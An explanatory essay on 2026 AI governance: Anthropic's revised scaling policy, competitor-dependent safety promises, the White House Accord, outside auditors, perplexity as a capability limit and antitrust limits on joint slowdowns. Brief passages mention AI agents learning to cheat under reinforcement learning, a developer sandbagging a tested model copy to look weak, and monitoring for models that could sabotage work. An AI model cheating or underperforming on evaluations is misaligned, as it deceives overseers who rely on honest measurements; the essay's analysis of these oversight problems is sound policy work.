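Congress has the broadest powers. It can demand documents, withhold money and write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into law. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July legislators called for the Minab findings to be published. Investigators had submitted them to the military's Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the findings were delayed for further review because the failures went back years. That is a plausible reason for some delay, but the findings were still secret four months after the legislators' demand.

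Courts heard Anthropic's complaint because the company could show that the government had damaged its business. Neither ruling considered whether any strike was lawful. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, partly because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", when mistakes are most likely to kill people.

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September, UN-backed experts cited possible US war crimes in the Iran strikes, according to a headline linked in Chennamkulath's article. The experts can publish their conclusions but cannot make the Pentagon hand over Maven's records. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States can veto any resolution of the UN Security Council.

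The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, is better placed to examine classified records. But the defense secretary can block an inquiry on national-security grounds, though he must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. Congress could narrow that discretion by requiring a review of the AI system's records after any strike that kills civilians, with a fixed deadline for reporting to congressional committees. The same law could let the inspector general tell the developer whether its model contributed to the mistake.

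## Safety measures that depend on competitors

Many safety measures achieve little unless competitors adopt them too. A developer that refuses to sell its model to the military may see a competitor win the contract. If a company holds back a dangerous model for six months while a rival releases a similar one in the second month, the public gains little safety and the careful company loses customers. This is a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the companies took care, but each bears the full burden of its own care and receives only part of the benefit. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around this problem in February 2026, and the new policy faced its first serious test in November.

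### How much one careful company can achieve

Suppose five companies develop frontier models, and each has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe. In this invented example, the risk is 1 per cent for each of four careful companies and 10 per cent for a careless one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 13.5 per cent.

| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
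| None | 13.5% |
| One careful company reaches zero | 12.7% |
| All four careful companies reach zero | 10.0% |
| The careless company reaches 1% | 4.9% |

Bringing the careless company up to its competitors' standard does about ten times as much good as making one careful company perfect.

A careful company could make matters worse by pausing. Suppose the pause cuts its own risk to zero, but its customers move to the careless company, which spends the extra revenue on faster development. If the careless company's risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall risk becomes 14.6 per cent. Even a rise to 10.9 per cent would cancel the benefit of the pause. But if the careless company responds to the pause by slowing down, and its risk halves from 10 to 5 per cent, the overall risk falls to 7.8 per cent. The value of acting alone therefore depends mostly on how competitors respond.

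In practice, the risks are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and may share the same flaws. Their similar methods also give a careful company more influence than the example suggests, since a safety technique it publishes could reduce everyone's risk.

### What Anthropic would do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out both what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The policy took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

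| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025 | A strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Models that help a well-funded team invent new ones | Extend those safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, but covering stronger attackers; probably RAND's security Level 4 |
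| Models that could sabotage important work | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that they will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Models that automate research | Search records of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test the models' conduct, publish reviewed reports | All of the above, and protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

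Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction about new weapons or automated research. Its reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

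Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic judges its own case, and its chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy make the final decision on each risk assessment.

### When a company may point to its competitors

Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is small. In the example, a careful company's marginal risk is about 0.9 percentage points.

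If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

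These rules make the reasoning visible but do not limit the risk. If five companies each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 22.6 per cent. If one closed, the risk would still be 18.5 per cent. Each company could truthfully argue that more than four-fifths of the danger would remain without it, and all five could continue. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company can change, but a regulator has to consider all five together.

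### Promises that depend on competitors' conduct

Anthropic has made three conditional promises. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
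| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Conditional promises can solve part of the problem. If every company would rather be careful as long as the others are, each needs only assurance that the others will be, and public promises backed by evidence can provide it. But competitors' promises will not stop a company that would rather race whatever the others do.

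Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. The public would most want somebody to stop in that situation, even though stopping alone may achieve the least then. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no promise requires it, which leaves the decision to the company.

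To keep these promises, companies also need information that they withhold from one another. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. An outside examiner with access to several companies could supply the missing evidence.

### Retreat or honesty?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, but Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, because a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the capability thresholds.

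Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself more tightly.

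The defence is an accurate reading of the old policy, but it also supports part of the criticism. The old policy gave Anthropic a reputation for firmness that depended partly on a misunderstanding.

Anthropic gives further reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to convince them, and governments acted slowly. It could have defined the stricter safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

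That worry is plausible because companies do imitate one another. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

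This "race to the top" probably works best for practices job candidates can see, such as publishing a policy or a test result. Candidates cannot easily tell whether a company would give up a year's revenue to keep a promise.

### The November test

Anthropic considers its research automated by AI if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers it automated if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal speed, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It compares that pace with both the progress it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

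Doubling the speed means achieving two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold each year, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also depends on computing power and other inputs.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had understated the acceleration.

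Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed in current models.

METR's estimate supports the finding but does not prove it. Performance on well-specified tasks is only part of AI ability, and METR used a different baseline from Anthropic's. The public also cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could speed up other developers.

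The concern behind the redactions is legitimate, since a method for automating research would be very useful to a careless rival. But the redactions also keep competitors from seeing why they should slow down. An examiner trusted by competitors and governments could read the full evidence and publish only its conclusion. METR's report is an early version of this arrangement.

The finding also bears on GovAI's earlier concern that companies avoid admitting they have reached a threshold when the admission would be expensive. Anthropic did admit it, which counts in favour of the new policy. But the company may have had little choice, because the filing was for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, and METR had just published its estimate.

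Under the policy, an outside reviewer must examine any significantly redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The trust approves the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and has 30 days to comment. It is unclear whether the November finding requires such a review, because Anthropic based it on expected progress rather than on a particular model. The finding probably did not trigger a promise to delay, because Anthropic could hardly show clear evidence that OpenAI would not soon reach the same point.

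Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This probably costs the company revenue and shows that it sometimes does more than its policy requires. But Anthropic can still use new models internally, where they speed up its research, and it can end the pause whenever it likes.

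The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in November for a "reckless race" towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document asks each company for four layers of protection:

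- controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed dates.

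| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. When the task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No consequence is automatic, but the administration could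 embarrass a company or buy less from it, and the Federal Trade Commission might treat a false claim of compliance as deception.

Even so, the accord addresses part of the collective action problem. Six competitors have agreed to do the same tasks by the same dates, so none of them loses an advantage by hiring an auditor first. But their internal standards may differ greatly, since each company has promised only to have some. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese companies. If the careless company in the example is one of these, most of the risk could remain even if the signatories keep every promise.

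### What an outside auditor could add

Auditors could give competitors the assurance they cannot get from one another's press releases. For instance, an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its unreleased models, without revealing how those models work. This can influence competitors only if someone outside the company learns the result. Under the accord, however, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and Stan notes that no deadline has been set for their work.

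Anthropic's rules for reviewers are more demanding in several respects. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, because that would give them a reason to be lenient. They also publish their findings, including disagreements with the company, but must leave out confidential information.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Anthropic wrote in July that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and six large companies now have to hire an auditor within four weeks of setting the deadline. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm that only checks whether its paperwork is complete. Such an audit would confirm that the company has a monitoring team without testing whether the team would notice an agent breaking into another company.

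Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could see problems as they develop, whereas an annual auditor sees only what is left in the records. But they might come to sympathise with the people they work beside, so it would help if a regulator or another outside body chose and paid them.

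### Has the government ruled out licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company would need official permission before training or releasing a sufficiently capable model. The requirement would bind every developer in the country, including those that refuse to make voluntary promises.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

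Under the clause, officials cannot use the voluntary system as a legal basis for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president can replace an executive order at any time. The clause does show that the administration did not want compulsory approval in June. The accord also came with no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

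The voluntary system is also hard for outsiders to judge. Officials finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tests with secret rules give companies little reassurance about their competitors.

Amodei now favours a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the most advanced development. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

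### A joint limit on capability

On the day Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

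If companies in the five-company example agreed to a shared limit on capability, each could stop there without losing customers to a more capable rival that had also agreed. But they would need a way to measure capability that all of them accepted.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

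perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity takes few resources to measure, and a developer can track it during training, before anyone uses the model. It may also show changes in the pace of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI published its own data on how well its models predicted unseen OpenAI code. METR calculated from those data that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

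Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. If a rule limited only perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, a company could stop improving prediction and put its money into reinforcement learning. That could make the models harder to control, since reinforcement learning also taught OpenAI's agents to cheat.

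A company near the limit would want its model to look weak, and it could easily game the test by adjusting the tested copy to predict badly while keeping its useful skills. Inspectors would have to test the same model that the company uses, on text that no developer had trained on. They would also have to correct for differences in how companies divide text into tokens, which change the score. Outsiders have not seen OpenAI's private code, but OpenAI could not share it with competitors for testing without giving away secrets.

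Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. A company could still be required to accept outside tests of its model's hacking, biology and research abilities if perplexity suddenly improved. The decision to continue would then depend on the test results and the safeguards. Someone would have to judge whether those safeguards were adequate, and companies judging their own would again have an incentive to be lenient.

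The limit would also lose its value if others did not join. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so if American companies stopped at the limit for a year, Chinese developers could plausibly pass it unless an international agreement bound them too.

### Could competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to withhold better AI models could look much like such a restriction, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

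On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim seems weak if public statements are the main evidence, because people can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if the companies had signed an agreement to limit capabilities.

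Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of work. Companies can probably share a warning about a dangerous flaw or a better way to test models without much legal risk. Agreeing on when to release a model, or how capable it may be, is probably riskier because companies compete on both. The accord has the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will need to discuss the two kinds of work separately.

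In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because large companies could use a safety agreement to delay a cheaper rival or protect their prices. Companies would learn from guidance which agreements officials are likely to challenge, but private customers such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

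Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself or letting a regulator do so. The companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. They could still lobby for a limit that suits them. The law would also bind developers that never signed the accord, at least those within reach of US courts.
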